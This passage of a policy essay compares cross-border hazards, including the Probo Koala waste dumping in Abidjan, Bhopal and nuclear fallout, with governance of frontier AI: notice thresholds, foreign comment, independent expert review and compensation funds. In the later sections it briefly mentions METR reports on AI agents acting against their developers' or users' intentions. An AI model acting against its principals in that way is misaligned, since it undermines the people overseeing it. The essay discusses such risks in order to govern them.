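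Under the Basel Convention, an importing country that does not reply has not consented to a shipment of hazardous waste. A country can also ban all such imports, and other members must respect the ban. Even if the importing country agrees, the exporting country must stop a shipment if it has reason to believe the waste will not be managed safely. Since December 2019, an amendment has forbidden the mostly rich countries bound by it from sending hazardous waste to poorer ones. SPREP explains that members can trade this waste with non-members, such as the United States, only under agreements that are at least as environmentally sound as the convention.

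All of this depends on governments, and the consent rule doesn't require anyone to ask the people who live beside the dump. On 19 August 2006 the *Probo Koala*, a ship chartered by the commodity trader Trafigura, brought 528 cubic metres of toxic waste to Abidjan, the largest city in Côte d'Ivoire. Trafigura had declined to have it treated in the Netherlands for about $620,000. A local company, Tommy, offered to take it for $17,000, according to allAfrica's *Twenty Years After Probo Koala, Africa Still Grapples With 'Waste Colonialism'* (2026). The waste ended up at 18 sites around the city. It killed 17 people by the official count and poisoned more than 100,000.

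Côte d'Ivoire already belonged to the Bamako Convention, a 1991 African treaty that bans all hazardous waste imports. Its officials knew that the ship carried industrial chemical waste, yet they let Trafigura unload it on condition that it found a company to treat it. In *Ligue Ivoirienne des Droits de l'Homme and Others v. Côte d'Ivoire* (2023), the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights held that this permission was itself a breach, and that the state had failed to make sure the company, Tommy, had the skills and equipment for the job.

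One judge, Tchikaya (2023), disagreed in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Blaise Tchikaya*. He thought the case against the state was not well established and attributed the damage to Trafigura. The company was certainly the source of the waste, but a right to refuse waste protects people only if their government uses it. A price 36 times lower than the Dutch one should have worried any official who asked about it.

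### Why states accept consent for waste but not for reactors

A government that refuses waste imports is exercising power over its own territory. A reactor stands on the builder's territory, so a neighbouring country's refusal would limit the builder's power there.

The Arbitral Tribunal's *Lake Lanoux Arbitration (France v. Spain)* (1957) is the classic ruling on whether a state needs its neighbour's agreement for a project that may affect that neighbour. France wanted to divert water from a lake in the Pyrenees that fed a river used by 18,000 Spanish farmers, and Spain argued that France needed its agreement first. The tribunal was satisfied that the scheme would not alter the river's water on the Spanish side. It held that requiring agreement would give Spain a "right of veto" and let one state block another from exercising authority in its own territory. France did have to negotiate in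 good faith and try to accommodate all the Spanish interests at stake, even those that were not legal rights. The Espoo Convention follows the same approach.

Fallout is harder to fit into this scheme because it too lands on a neighbour's territory. In 1973 Australia claimed before the International Court of Justice that French fallout on its territory violated its sovereignty, but the court never ruled on the point. If the court had agreed, the reasoning behind the Basel Convention would have extended naturally to open-air tests. It would extend less easily to reactors, which expose neighbours to a small chance of contamination rather than a certainty of it.

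Consent is also more practical to require for waste exports than for reactors. An exporter needs the consent of one importing country and perhaps a few transit countries, and it can treat the waste at home if they refuse. A reactor's neighbours are fixed. The Netherlands consulted ten countries about running its Borssele reactor for longer. If each had a veto and a 1 in 20 chance of using it, the chance that all ten would agree would be only about 60 per cent. A government could also threaten a veto to extract money or an unrelated favour.

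### When a government settles for the victims

The people of Abidjan did not consent to the dumping of toxic waste in their city, and the victims had no say in the settlement. On 13 February 2007, less than six months after the dumping, the Ivorian government dropped all present and future claims against Trafigura in return for 95 billion CFA francs. Down To Earth's *Trafigura reaches US $197 million settlement with Ivory Coast* (2007) reports that the company accepted no liability. Three of its executives left prison the day after the settlement.

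Of the total, 22 billion was for the clean-up and 73 billion for damage to the state and the victims. If 100,000 victims had shared the 73 billion, each would have received about $1,500. The African Court saw no evidence that the money had reached the victims. More than 16,000 people took part in cases in the national courts, which compensated at most seven of them because the others could not prove that the waste had caused their injuries.

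People who sued abroad did better at first. In 2009 Trafigura settled with about 30,000 claimants in London for some £30 million, or £1,000 each. Part of the money then disappeared in Côte d'Ivoire. Amnesty International's *Missing millions must reach Trafigura toxic waste victims* (2011) found that thousands of people were still waiting for payment five years after the dumping.

The African Court's remedy was more inventive than anything the Bhopal victims or the Marshallese obtained. The Court's summary, *Ivorian League for Human Rights and Others v. Republic of Côte d'Ivoire* (2023), explains that the victims had taken no part in negotiating the agreement, so nobody could hold it against them, and that the state could not fairly keep the benefit of a deal that had violated their rights. The judges ordered the state to set up, within a year, a compensation fund that could draw on the Trafigura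 money, and to account publicly for how it had used that money. In August 2026 the victims were still waiting for the fund. Côte d'Ivoire had meanwhile withdrawn the declaration that allowed individuals and campaign groups to bring cases against it at the Court, so later victims cannot use the same route.

India and the Marshall Islands also signed away their people's claims before anyone knew the full extent of the harm. All three governments had their own reasons to want an agreement. India had licensed the plant in Bhopal, Côte d'Ivoire had let the waste ashore, and the Marshall Islands was negotiating its independence. Of the three populations, only the Marshallese could vote on the terms.

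Governments should sometimes settle on victims' behalf. Thousands of claims failed in Abidjan, where each person had to prove what had caused their illness, and a single negotiator can get more from a company than many desperate ones. But victims need some control over the negotiator. India's Supreme Court suggested one form of control when it held that victims should be told of a proposed settlement and be able to comment on it. It later added another safeguard by making the government cover any shortfall in compensation. A state that may share the blame should also need independent approval to settle. The drawback of these safeguards is that a company will pay less for a settlement that victims can still overturn.

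### For and against a say for distant populations

Most of the hearings in these cases did not change who had the power to decide. The American planning scholar Sherry Arnstein called this tokenism in her 1969 article *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*. Her ladder has eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She classed informing, consulting and placating people as tokenism, since officials can do all three and then decide as they like, and by this standard the whole Espoo procedure is tokenism.

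That seems too harsh. The ladder treats more control as better in every case, but the people of Ailuk needed a ship to take them off the atoll more urgently than they needed a vote. Hearing people can also improve a decision even when they have no power over it. The Marshallese asked for training about unsafe drinking water because they knew what had happened on Rongelap, and Rajkumar Keswani saw a danger in Bhopal that ministers dismissed. A 2008 National Research Council review of the evidence concluded that public participation, when done well, improves the quality and legitimacy of environmental decisions. Most of that evidence came from inside the United States, where officials have more reason to listen to Americans than to foreigners.

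The record may also look worse than it should because disasters and lawsuits are well documented. Most Espoo consultations end without a memorable dispute, and a project that planners moved after a neighbour objected may leave no trace. So the table cannot show how often consultation fails, though it is better evidence of how it fails. People most need protection when a government is determined to go ahead.

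Distant publics can be wrong about risk, too. Fear of the Fukushima water hurt Japanese fishermen far more than the radiation is ever likely to. But officials were wrong about Rongelap, the Nevada fallout and the Bhopal plant, and their errors suited their plans. Both sides can be wrong, which is a reason to let outsiders check the figures rather than let either side's fears or assurances settle the matter.

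A right to refuse a project is harder to defend than a requirement to tell people beforehand, show them the data and pay for any harm. A veto over a reactor might keep a coal plant running, and coal smoke also crosses borders and does harm every day. Refusal may also just move the danger, as when the ship that Manfredonia turned away went to Taranto. The other requirements avoid these problems because they add cost and some delay but do not block the project.

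## What carries over to people outside the countries that build frontier AI

A few companies decide what frontier AI to train, how to test it and when to release it. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Their governments can overrule them, but American rules are light. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) recounts that President Trump revoked an earlier executive order on AI safety and that California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks in 2024. A year later, California passed a milder law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

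People outside the countries that build frontier AI are already exposed to its risks. Japanese businesses reported 2,094 personal data breaches to the privacy regulator between 1 April and 16 October 2026, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous financial year. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that 830 of them came in the first 16 days of October and that AI tools are believed to have helped in many. September had 303, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), so the daily rate of reports rose about fivefold. The number of separate attacks may have risen less, because one attack on a cloud provider can lead many of its customers to report a breach.

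The people whose records leaked had no part in deciding how capable those tools should be or who could use them. They cannot tell which country's decisions to blame. News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* reports a suspicion that the hackers used Chinese-developed AI. It also quotes security experts who blame slow decisions inside Japanese organisations for letting the damage spread, so stricter rules abroad would have removed only part of the risk.

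### How AI differs from the earlier cases

A reactor threatens a limited number of countries, but people can misuse an AI model almost anywhere, so there is no short list of neighbours to notify. The country that built the model is also exposed, which gives it a reason to be careful that the United States lacked when it tested bombs at Bikini.

Companies rather than governments make most of the decisions about frontier AI, so Bhopal is the closest precedent. Most of the law on cross-border harm binds states, so it reaches companies only if their governments choose to regulate them.

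AI models are also released far faster than power stations are built. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, lists an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol published in June 2026 and one of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 published in September. If a ruling on a model took as long as the one on Hinkley Point C, hardly anyone would still be using the model when the ruling came.

The benefits of AI cross borders as well. Pacific islanders stood to gain nothing from the release of water at Fukushima, but a nurse in Ghana can use an American model the day it comes out. Delaying a release withholds those benefits from some of the people the delay is meant to protect.

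Finally, harm from AI is harder to trace to its cause. No doctor could prove that fallout had caused a particular cancer, but scientists could at least measure the fallout. A hacker who uses an AI model to find a weakness in a hospital's computers may leave no evidence of which model they used, or that they used one at all.

### What part other countries have now

The United Nations has given every country a place to talk about AI. In 2025 the General Assembly set up an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel to inform it. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at 163 country delegations and more than 3,000 participants, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a commentary by three legal scholars, puts it at nearly 170 states and more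 than 4,200. Co-chair Egriselda López of El Salvador described many member states as "eager to finally have a say", according to the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

People outside the countries that build frontier AI have so far been given a hearing. The chairs' summary, published on 8 September, records broad agreement that AI holds promise and that countries are very unequally equipped to develop or govern it. The next chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have to seek "common understandings" on priorities. The second Dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation (2026) explains in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* that these understandings will feed into a wider United Nations review of digital policy in September 2027. Neither meeting can bind a company. *The UN Has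 Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from the same research centre, argues that universal membership makes the forum legitimate but also makes agreement harder.

Access to the technology was the recurring theme of governments' statements in Geneva, and many governments did not go there to ask for protection. EJIL: Talk! found that the statements said very little about a forum for keeping AI from threatening peace or security. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, spoke jointly with China, which is one of the states making the decisions about AI. Their statement never mentioned human rights, which the European Union, Australia and Uruguay all stressed. Exposed countries therefore should not be assumed to share one position, or to be cautious.

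The scientific panel has 40 members, with no more than two from any one country. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. On 1 July the panel published a preliminary report covering seven areas, from security to child safety. The panel warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

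The UN's AI panel gives small countries a source of advice that no company controls, which the Marshallese did not have in 1954. But its task is to synthesise existing research, and it has no right to inspect a company's models or records. It also has to keep the trust of both scientists and governments. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, written by a former negotiator for 134 developing countries, warns that scientific bodies lose authority when they fail to balance the two.

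A separate series of summits has been held in Britain, South Korea, France and India. Their most concrete result came in Seoul in May 2024, when 16 companies, including American and Chinese ones, promised to publish policies on how they would handle severe risks. Britain and South Korea, which host few frontier developers, obtained that promise. But it is voluntary, and some of the companies already had such policies. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that agreement between the United States and China, the two main deciding states, has since become less likely.

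The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted the first binding treaty on AI in May 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union were among the first to sign it, though signing alone does not bind a state to its terms. China has not signed. The treaty requires its parties to assess AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to consider, where appropriate, the views of people whose rights may be affected. It does not cover national defence, and it lets states exempt activities that protect national security. It also largely exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, so it would not cover much of what a company does before releasing a model. Druzin and colleagues object that it does not specifically address the risk of human extinction.

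### Do states already have a duty to regulate?

Druzin and colleagues argue that they do, even without a new treaty. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but they generally accept that the chance is not zero.
2. Under the precautionary principle, when harm could be grave and irreversible, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for putting off preventive measures.
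3. This is a general principle of international law, so it applies to states that have signed no treaty on AI.
4. Human rights law requires states to protect life as well as to refrain from taking it. Combined with the precautionary principle, that duty obliges them to regulate AI before anyone has proved the danger.

Critics attack the second step. During the debate on the vetoed Californian bill, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that the bill would make developers "engage in speculative fiction". An older objection is that the principle can forbid anything, including regulation itself, since regulating AI also carries risks, such as delaying a medicine that AI would have helped to find. That is a good reason to reject a version of the principle that bans anything that could conceivably cause a disaster. The objection mostly doesn't apply to a more modest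 version, which requires governments to study a grave danger and take affordable precautions.

The third step is weaker than it looks because lawyers still dispute what the precautionary principle requires and whether it binds states. In its 2010 judgment on Uruguay's pulp mills, the International Court of Justice accepted that a precautionary approach might help interpret a treaty, but refused to make Uruguay prove that its mills were safe.

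For people abroad, the fourth step matters most, because human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's jurisdiction. In 2018 the United Nations committee that monitors the main civil rights treaty said that a state must also protect people abroad whose lives its activities threaten directly and foreseeably. The United States does not accept that it owes treaty duties to people outside its territory, and China has never ratified the treaty. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to hear young Portuguese people's climate complaint against 32 foreign governments, ruling that the applicants were not within those states' jurisdiction. The court would probably take the same view of a complaint about another country's AI.

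The argument also concerns extinction, so even if it succeeds, it would not help the people whose data leaked in Japan, who would have to rely on the ordinary duty of due diligence. The International Law Commission limited its articles on prevention to physical harm, but the duty has an older and broader basis. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights. It is unsettled whether that covers a model hosted in Virginia that a gang in a third country uses against a shop in Osaka, and it would be hard to prove that the United States knowingly allowed it.

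No government can yet be confident of winning such a case, and none could bring one against the United States or China without that country's consent. The argument is more useful in negotiations, where a government can ask what precautions the deciding state takes and why it considers them sufficient.

### Why liability law stops at the border

If prevention fails, people harmed by AI could try to sue. Tran argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) that national liability law works poorly for AI that is developed, adapted and used in different countries. Suppose a company in South-East Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American company's free model, and the chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice. The patient can probably sue the local company, but it may have no insurance and little money. It is unclear whether the American developer is liable too, which country's law applies, and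 whether the patient could prove what went wrong inside the model.

If people harmed by AI sue in the United States, a judge may send them back to their own courts, as happened after Bhopal. AI companies are in one respect easier for local courts to reach than Union Carbide was after it sold its Indian shares, because many have customers and offices in the countries where the harm occurs.

Tran is too pessimistic about large markets. The European Union's revised law on defective products treats software as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply it. If the maker is outside the Union, an injured person can claim against the importer or the maker's European representative. Courts can also presume a defect when the technical evidence is too difficult for the victim to produce. The law removes several of the obstacles Tran describes for people in Europe. It does little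 for people in small countries, which have less power to impose such terms, and it covers injury and damage to property or data but not the exposure of private records. The Union never adopted a second law that would have made it easier to sue when someone's negligence leads to harm from AI.

### Notice based on a list

The Espoo Convention's list defines some projects by their size, and the nearest equivalent for AI is computing power. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. An American company that wants to sell in Europe must therefore tell a foreign authority about its largest models. Other countries could ask for the same notice, or the Commission could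 share the notices it receives with them.

A numerical threshold avoids the argument that delayed the Hinkley case for years, because people only have to agree that the developer has done a certain amount of computation, not that a disaster is likely. But the threshold goes out of date. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years a developer could use an eighth of the threshold amount to build a model as dangerous as one at the threshold today.

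The notice would also have to come early. METR has argued since January 2025 that a model can be dangerous before its public release, for instance if someone steals it or the company's own staff use it in risky ways. A treaty that required notice only at release would not cover that period. Notice at release would also come too late for a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall them. But rivals would learn from notice before training what a company is planning, so companies would resist it, and governments would probably claim a national security exception, as Poland did for its border barrier.

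Notice is the easiest of the earlier arrangements to copy because it places little burden on a company and doesn't stop it from doing anything. But notice is of little use alone, since a government can hardly prepare for a large model if it knows the model is coming but not what it can do.

### Assessment open to foreign comment

An Espoo assessment of a new model would describe what it might do if misused, how the developer had tested it, what remained unknown and what the alternatives were, including not training it. People abroad could comment before the developer decided. Developers already write part of such an assessment. Anthropic, for example, published a report on the risks of its models in August 2026. The Council of Europe treaty calls for members to consider affected people's views when they assess risks, but it gives foreigners no right to comment.

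Time would be the main obstacle. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's claims about the models it had on 15 July. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks later, although its evaluators had far more access than any member of the public. Anthropic had meanwhile released Claude Opus 5.5. Finland's neighbours had eleven weeks to comment on its nuclear regulations. A similar period for every AI model would either delay each release by months or end after the release.

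Finland consulted on general rules rather than on one reactor, which suggests a similar approach for AI. Foreign governments and citizens could comment on the policies a company follows when testing and releasing all its models, or on the standards regulators set. These policies and standards change less often than the models do, and translating them is now cheap.

Unlike a government under Espoo, a company would not have to take the comments into account unless its own government required it to, and a company that invited comments voluntarily could stop doing so. Groups with an interest in the outcome could also use AI to send thousands of plausible comments in other people's names. Collecting comments through national authorities, as Sweden did for Finland's regulations, would be safer, but people would then depend on their own officials to pass them on.

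### Independent experts and secret evidence

A panel for AI like the one the Pacific islands appointed over Fukushima would need access to models before their release, to test results and to staff. METR recently had similar access at Anthropic, and its experience shows that an outside group can learn a lot this way, though little of what it learns may reach anyone else.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This matters to people everywhere because faster progress leaves less time to prepare. METR had access to measurements from training, the use of computing power, scores for unreleased models, internal forecasts and interviews with staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of this access as unprecedented.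 METR concluded that the models' capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase.

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that evidence had been removed, and say whether its findings depended on that evidence. It listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and said that much of the hidden evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

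The secrecy is a problem because experts could read the evidence differently, so others need to see it to judge whether they would have reached the same conclusion. If the evidence were clear, readers could reasonably accept an honest expert's summary. In French Polynesia, outsiders found apparent errors in the official dose estimates only after France declassified the records.

Anthropic's reason is still serious. If the details helped competitors move faster, publishing them could increase the danger to the people who want to see them. France and the United States also had real secrets to protect, but they withheld fallout measurements that would have helped nobody build a bomb. The problem is that a company decides for itself which cuts its reason justifies. Some reviews need fewer cuts. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk of AI agents acting against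 their developers' wishes at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that nothing important to its conclusions had been cut beyond what the report noted.

Even a heavily cut review can be useful. METR also read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the public version could not have made that judgment as confidently.

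The other problem for people outside the United States is that they did not choose METR. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full evidence, but that would help only Americans' representatives. Other countries would be better served if they could nominate a few experts of their own to see the evidence under the same confidentiality rules and say publicly whether they agreed with the conclusions. The international task force on the Fukushima water is a partial precedent. An American AI company is very unlikely to admit a Chinese expert, but someone from a country with no frontier developer would pose less of a commercial threat.

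This could fail in two ways. A company that dislikes a review's findings can refuse access for the next one unless a law requires it to cooperate. Each additional person who holds secrets is also another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

### A standing body for complaints

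Nobody can currently take a complaint about a frontier model to the UN Dialogue or its scientific panel. The Council of Europe treaty requires members to provide remedies and a way to complain to national authorities, but it creates no international committee that an individual can approach.

People in other countries can complain about American companies through a little-known system. Around fifty governments, including the American one, have adopted guidelines for multinational companies written by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Each government must keep an office that receives complaints about its companies' conduct anywhere in the world. Someone in Nairobi who believed that an American developer had ignored a known danger could file a complaint in Washington without showing that the company had broken any law. The office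 can offer mediation, but the company may decline, and the office cannot order it to do anything. China has not adopted the guidelines.

A body designed for AI would need investigators as well as mediators. In July 2026 METR set out what questions outside researchers should answer after an AI agent has acted against its users' or developers' intentions, what access they would need and how they should share what they find. A complaints body could work the same way. It could receive reports from anywhere and compare them, which may reveal faults that look like bad luck in any one country.

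A new body's rulings would usually come after the AI model in question had been replaced. This delay would do less damage than it did with reactors. The Hinkley complaints made no difference until Britain's next power station, years later. AI companies release new models within months, so a finding about one model could affect the next almost at once, if the company cares about the body's findings. Belarus cared little about the Espoo rulings, and the United States has left the UN Human Rights Council. The new body would do better to start with companies that have promised to cooperate than to wait for every host government to join.

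### A compensation fund agreed before harm

Tran looks at schemes that set the terms of compensation before any harm occurs, which nobody did for the Marshallese or for the victims in Bhopal and Abidjan. Tran does not propose a particular scheme for AI.

One model is the American system for nuclear accidents, which dates from 1957. Each reactor operator had to buy private insurance, worth $50 million to $65 million by Tran's account, and the government covered losses above that up to a limit. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a pool that all operators must pay into after a serious accident. AI companies could likewise buy private insurance, with a joint pool to cover losses above that and their governments to cover losses beyond the pool.

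The other model is a scheme that international agencies set up during the Covid-19 pandemic to compensate people in 92 poorer countries who suffered serious side effects from donated vaccines, whether or not anyone was at fault. A levy of ten cents a dose paid for it. This model is closer to what people outside the countries that build frontier AI need, because it worked in countries with weak courts and hardly any insurance.

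Many legal scholars favour paying victims of AI without requiring proof of fault, but Tran finds that far fewer want governments to bear the whole cost. Vaccines protected the public in an emergency, whereas companies develop AI largely for profit. If taxpayers covered the losses, the companies would keep the gains and have less reason to be careful. This is a good argument for making the companies pay first, but not for rejecting a fund, because without one the victims bear the loss, and they are even less to blame than the taxpayers.

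Deciding who qualifies is harder. The American law for downwinders could rely on lists of counties and diseases, but AI has no equivalent of a fallout map. A fund could presume that a model contributed to the harm from an attack if the developer's records showed that someone had used the model in it. Companies would then have to keep such records and give investigators access to them. This would work for models that people use through a company's servers, but not for models they download and run themselves. If only developers of hosted models had to pay into the fund, developers would have a reason to prefer releasing downloadable ones.

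Scale also limits what a fund could do. Paying $10 for each of the 260 million records counted in Japan would cost $2.6 billion, and that covers only one country for half a year. A fund for AI would have to concentrate on severe injuries and large losses, and someone would have to promise to top it up. The Marshallese awards went largely unpaid because no one had made such a promise. A fund would be no use for the worst dangers that Druzin and colleagues have in mind.

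### Should host states decide alone?

Some governments and companies would reject all five arrangements on principle. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. There are practical reasons for this position. Only the host state can inspect a company's offices, compel its staff to testify and close its data centres. A committee of 190 governments would take years to agree on a measure that one government could impose in a week. Some of its members would try to obtain the technology, and others would press for faster releases, because many of them asked for access in Geneva. The United States and China also already have a reason to prevent a catastrophe, because it would harm their own citizens too.

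The last point holds only for dangers that would reach everyone. An American voter loses little when a Japanese clothing shop's customers have their data stolen, and may own shares in the company whose model was used in the theft. Even for the largest dangers, the rivalry between the two host states discourages slowing down. American and Chinese developers can each refuse to do so for the reason Mason Sears gave in 1954, that the rival would carry on. People in other countries share the risk of that race but would gain much less from either side winning, so they are better placed to question whether it is necessary.

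None of the five arrangements would create a committee of 190 governments, so the strong objections to such a committee don't apply to them. A host state could keep control of every decision about its companies and still notify other countries, let their experts examine the evidence, and require the companies to insure foreigners against harm. Its best remaining objection is the risk of leaks, which is a reason to limit who sees the most sensitive material.

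Host states already do not decide entirely alone. Leverage did more than anything else to change decisions in the earlier cases, and several countries without leading AI companies have some. The most advanced chips come mainly from Taiwan, the machines that print them from the Netherlands, and much of the specialised memory from South Korea. The European Union can set conditions for selling to some 450 million people. In return for supplies or market access, these governments could ask for notice, access for experts or a compensation fund, and ask that the terms cover everyone.

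Most countries in Africa, Latin America and the Pacific have nothing comparable to withhold. Tran notes that companies may find it simpler to follow European rules everywhere, which could benefit these countries. But they would be relying on someone else's government, as the Marshallese relied on India in 1954, and that government would bargain first for its own people.
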